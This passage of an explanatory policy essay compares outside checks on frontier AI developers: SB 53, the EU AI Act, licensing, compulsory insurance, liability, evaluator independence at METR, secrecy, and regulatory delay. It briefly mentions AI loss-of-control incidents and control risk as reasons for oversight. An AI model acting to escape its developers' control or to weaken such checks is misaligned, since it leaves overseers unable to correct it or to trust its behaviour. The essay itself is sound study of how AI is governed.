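California's frontier AI law, SB 53, took effect in January 2026. Developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue must publish a safety framework, follow it, and explain any significant changes within 30 days. They must also send the state confidential summaries of the catastrophic risks from using their models internally. Companies must report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury.

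SB 53 forbids false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, so a company could be fined for an over-optimistic report. But the law does not require an outside audit, and the state cannot use it to block a model. The largest fine is $1 million per violation, at most 0.2 per cent of a covered company's yearly revenue. A loss of control counts as an incident only if it causes death or injury, so the attack on Hugging Face would not have qualified on that ground.

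The European Union's AI Act goes further by letting the European Commission demand documents about the most capable general-purpose models, test them, and require a company to restrict or withdraw one from the European market. That power is much less useful against models that have not gone on sale, such as those in OpenAI's July tests.

In 2025, US senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced a bill that would require developers to submit advanced models to a federal testing programme before releasing them. Developers who released a model without taking part would pay at least $1 million a day. Amodei has proposed a federal law with five parts: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a limit on how fast AI can improve itself, and slower development at the frontier. He would leave states free to pass stricter rules in most areas.

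A licence would be a stronger check than any of these because the company would have to show that a model is safe before launch, rather than a government having to show that it is dangerous to stop the launch. When the evidence was unclear, the launch would then wait instead of going ahead. Evidence on control risk is so thin that the choice of who bears the burden of proof could decide most cases.

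A licence is only as reliable as the evidence behind it, though. Regulators approved flecainide for a narrow group of patients, and doctors assumed it would help many others. An AI licence based on alignment scores could give the public the same false confidence.

### Compulsory insurance

Governments could also require developers to insure against the damage their models might do. An insurer loses money if it underestimates the danger, so it has no reason to share the developer's optimism. In the earlier example of a start-up with three months of cash, launching the untested agent had an 80 per cent chance of destroying $20 million worth of customers' data. An insurer would have to charge at least $16 million to cover the expected loss, and the start-up could not launch because it could not pay that much.

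Insurance works best for accidents that are common enough to price and small enough to pay for. Insurers have no record of past losses to use in pricing a serious loss of control of AI. Even if an insurer knew that the chance of a $10 trillion disaster was 1 in 1,000, and collected a fair premium of $10 billion, it could not pay the claim, and no payout would help if the disaster killed everyone. American nuclear operators must carry insurance and contribute to a shared fund after an accident, but the law caps what they owe, and the public bears the rest of the risk.

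In 2024 the law professor Gabriel Weil suggested a partial solution to this problem. After a smaller accident, courts could add punitive damages for the much larger disaster the company had risked, and the law could require insurance against those damages. Suppose an AI system does $10 million of damage in an incident that had a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a $1 trillion loss. The expected loss from the larger disaster was $100 million, so the company would owe $110 million in all. The proposal's weakness is that a court would have to estimate the 1 in 10,000 probability from the same disputed evidence as everyone else.

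In a passage that Mowshowitz quotes, Amodei supports liability alongside regulation and does not want compliance with an AI law to protect a company from lawsuits. An insurer or regulator can refuse permission before harm occurs, whereas a lawsuit comes after it.

The table compares the outsiders' position under each arrangement. The last two rows are proposals.

| Check | Who chooses the outsiders | Who pays them | What they see | Can they stop a model? |
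|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Anthropic | METR's funders | Internal data and staff | No |
| Auditors under the Accord | The company | Probably the company | What their contract covers | No |
| SB 53 | The state | Taxpayers | Company reports, some confidential | No |
| EU AI Act | The EU | Taxpayers | Documents and models they ask for | Yes, on the European market |
| Licensing body | The government | Taxpayers or developers' fees | What the law allows | Yes |
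| Compulsory insurer | The company | The company | What they ask for before quoting | Yes, if all of them refuse |

A developer choosing among independent insurers may still pick one that underestimates the risk. If ten insurers estimate the risk and the developer picks the cheapest, the most optimistic insurer sets the price. The plants in Gujarat were also free to choose their auditors. A pool in which all the insurers share each risk would reduce the problem.

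### Whether the outsiders stay independent

Critics worry that evaluators will come to see things as the company does. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that METR is not a meaningful check, because it has too few staff and Anthropic could take away any authority METR has. Some METR employees have strong social ties to people at AI companies, and METR works from a research centre that also hosts some of those companies' staff. METR disclosed these ties itself, but an accountant with similar ties might have to decline an audit.

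Amodei compares embedded evaluators to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks. Those supervisors have also had trouble with capture. Carmen Segarra, an examiner whom the Federal Reserve Bank of New York had assigned to Goldman Sachs, lost her job in 2012 after criticising Goldman's policy on conflicts of interest. She had secretly recorded colleagues who seemed reluctant to challenge Goldman. The New York Fed denied that her criticism was the reason she lost her job, and a court dismissed her lawsuit.

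Bank supervisors have legal powers that METR lacks. In 2018, after Wells Fargo's staff had opened millions of accounts without customers' permission, the Federal Reserve barred the bank from growing beyond its size at the end of 2017, a limit that lasted until 2025. If a regulator could impose a similar limit on a developer's training runs, the developer would find it much harder to ignore evaluators' findings.

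METR has so far behaved better than Gyges's argument would predict, since it publicly questioned Anthropic's account of a figure that mattered to the company. But it has not yet had to tell a company to abandon a model worth billions of dollars. Assigning evaluators at random and rotating them regularly would reduce the influence of friendships, and public funding would reduce the influence of money. None of these measures would correct an assumption that evaluators share with developers, such as the belief that somebody will build the system anyway.

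### Secrecy

Anthropic has a serious reason for redacting METR's evidence. If the company has found ways to make AI improve faster, publishing them could help a less careful developer catch up. Secrets can also leak from more places when more outsiders have access to them. METR reported two security incidents of its own in 2026. In one, attackers stole a key to public models, though METR believes they reached nothing sensitive.

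Cotra, who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, argues that it is too early to talk about auditing, because auditors check claims against a standard and nobody has settled how to measure control risk. Researchers will need to argue over the evidence in public before they can agree on a standard, and they cannot do that if only a few trusted evaluators have access to it.

Companies could show the full evidence to more people without publishing it. Mowshowitz thinks Congress should demand Anthropic's unredacted material, by subpoena if necessary. In clinical trials, a monitoring board keeps its data secret during the trial, and the researchers normally publish the results afterwards. AI companies could similarly release redacted evidence after a fixed period, perhaps a year, by which time most of it would be of little use to competitors. Cotra's concern would remain for the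 newest models, which are the ones people most need to judge.

### Slow regulators and urgent causes

Mission-driven developers have good reason to fear a slow regulator. We assumed earlier that AI would prevent 6 million deaths a year. At that rate, holding a model back for eleven weeks, about as long as METR's assessment took, would result in around 1.3 million deaths that AI could have prevented. People also tend to blame regulators more for a disaster they allowed than for cures they delayed, which makes regulators cautious.

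But outside checks do not always cause delays. METR did its assessment while Anthropic carried on working, and a monitoring board can end a trial early because a treatment works. In 1986, a board recommended stopping a trial of the drug AZT in AIDS patients after 19 of the 137 patients on placebo had died, compared with 1 of the 145 taking AZT. The patients on placebo could then have the drug.

Covid-19 vaccines were at least as urgent as anything AI developers are working on, and their trials had monitoring boards too. AstraZeneca paused its trials in September 2020 after a volunteer fell ill. The British trial resumed within a week, while the American one took more than six weeks. Pfizer's vaccine received emergency authorisation in the United States less than five months after its main trial began. Regulators moved that quickly because they had agreed in advance what evidence they needed,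 had plenty of staff and reviewed the data as it arrived. AI regulators have none of these advantages yet. A government that wanted its regulators ready for the next urgent launch would have to start preparing them before the developer asked for permission.
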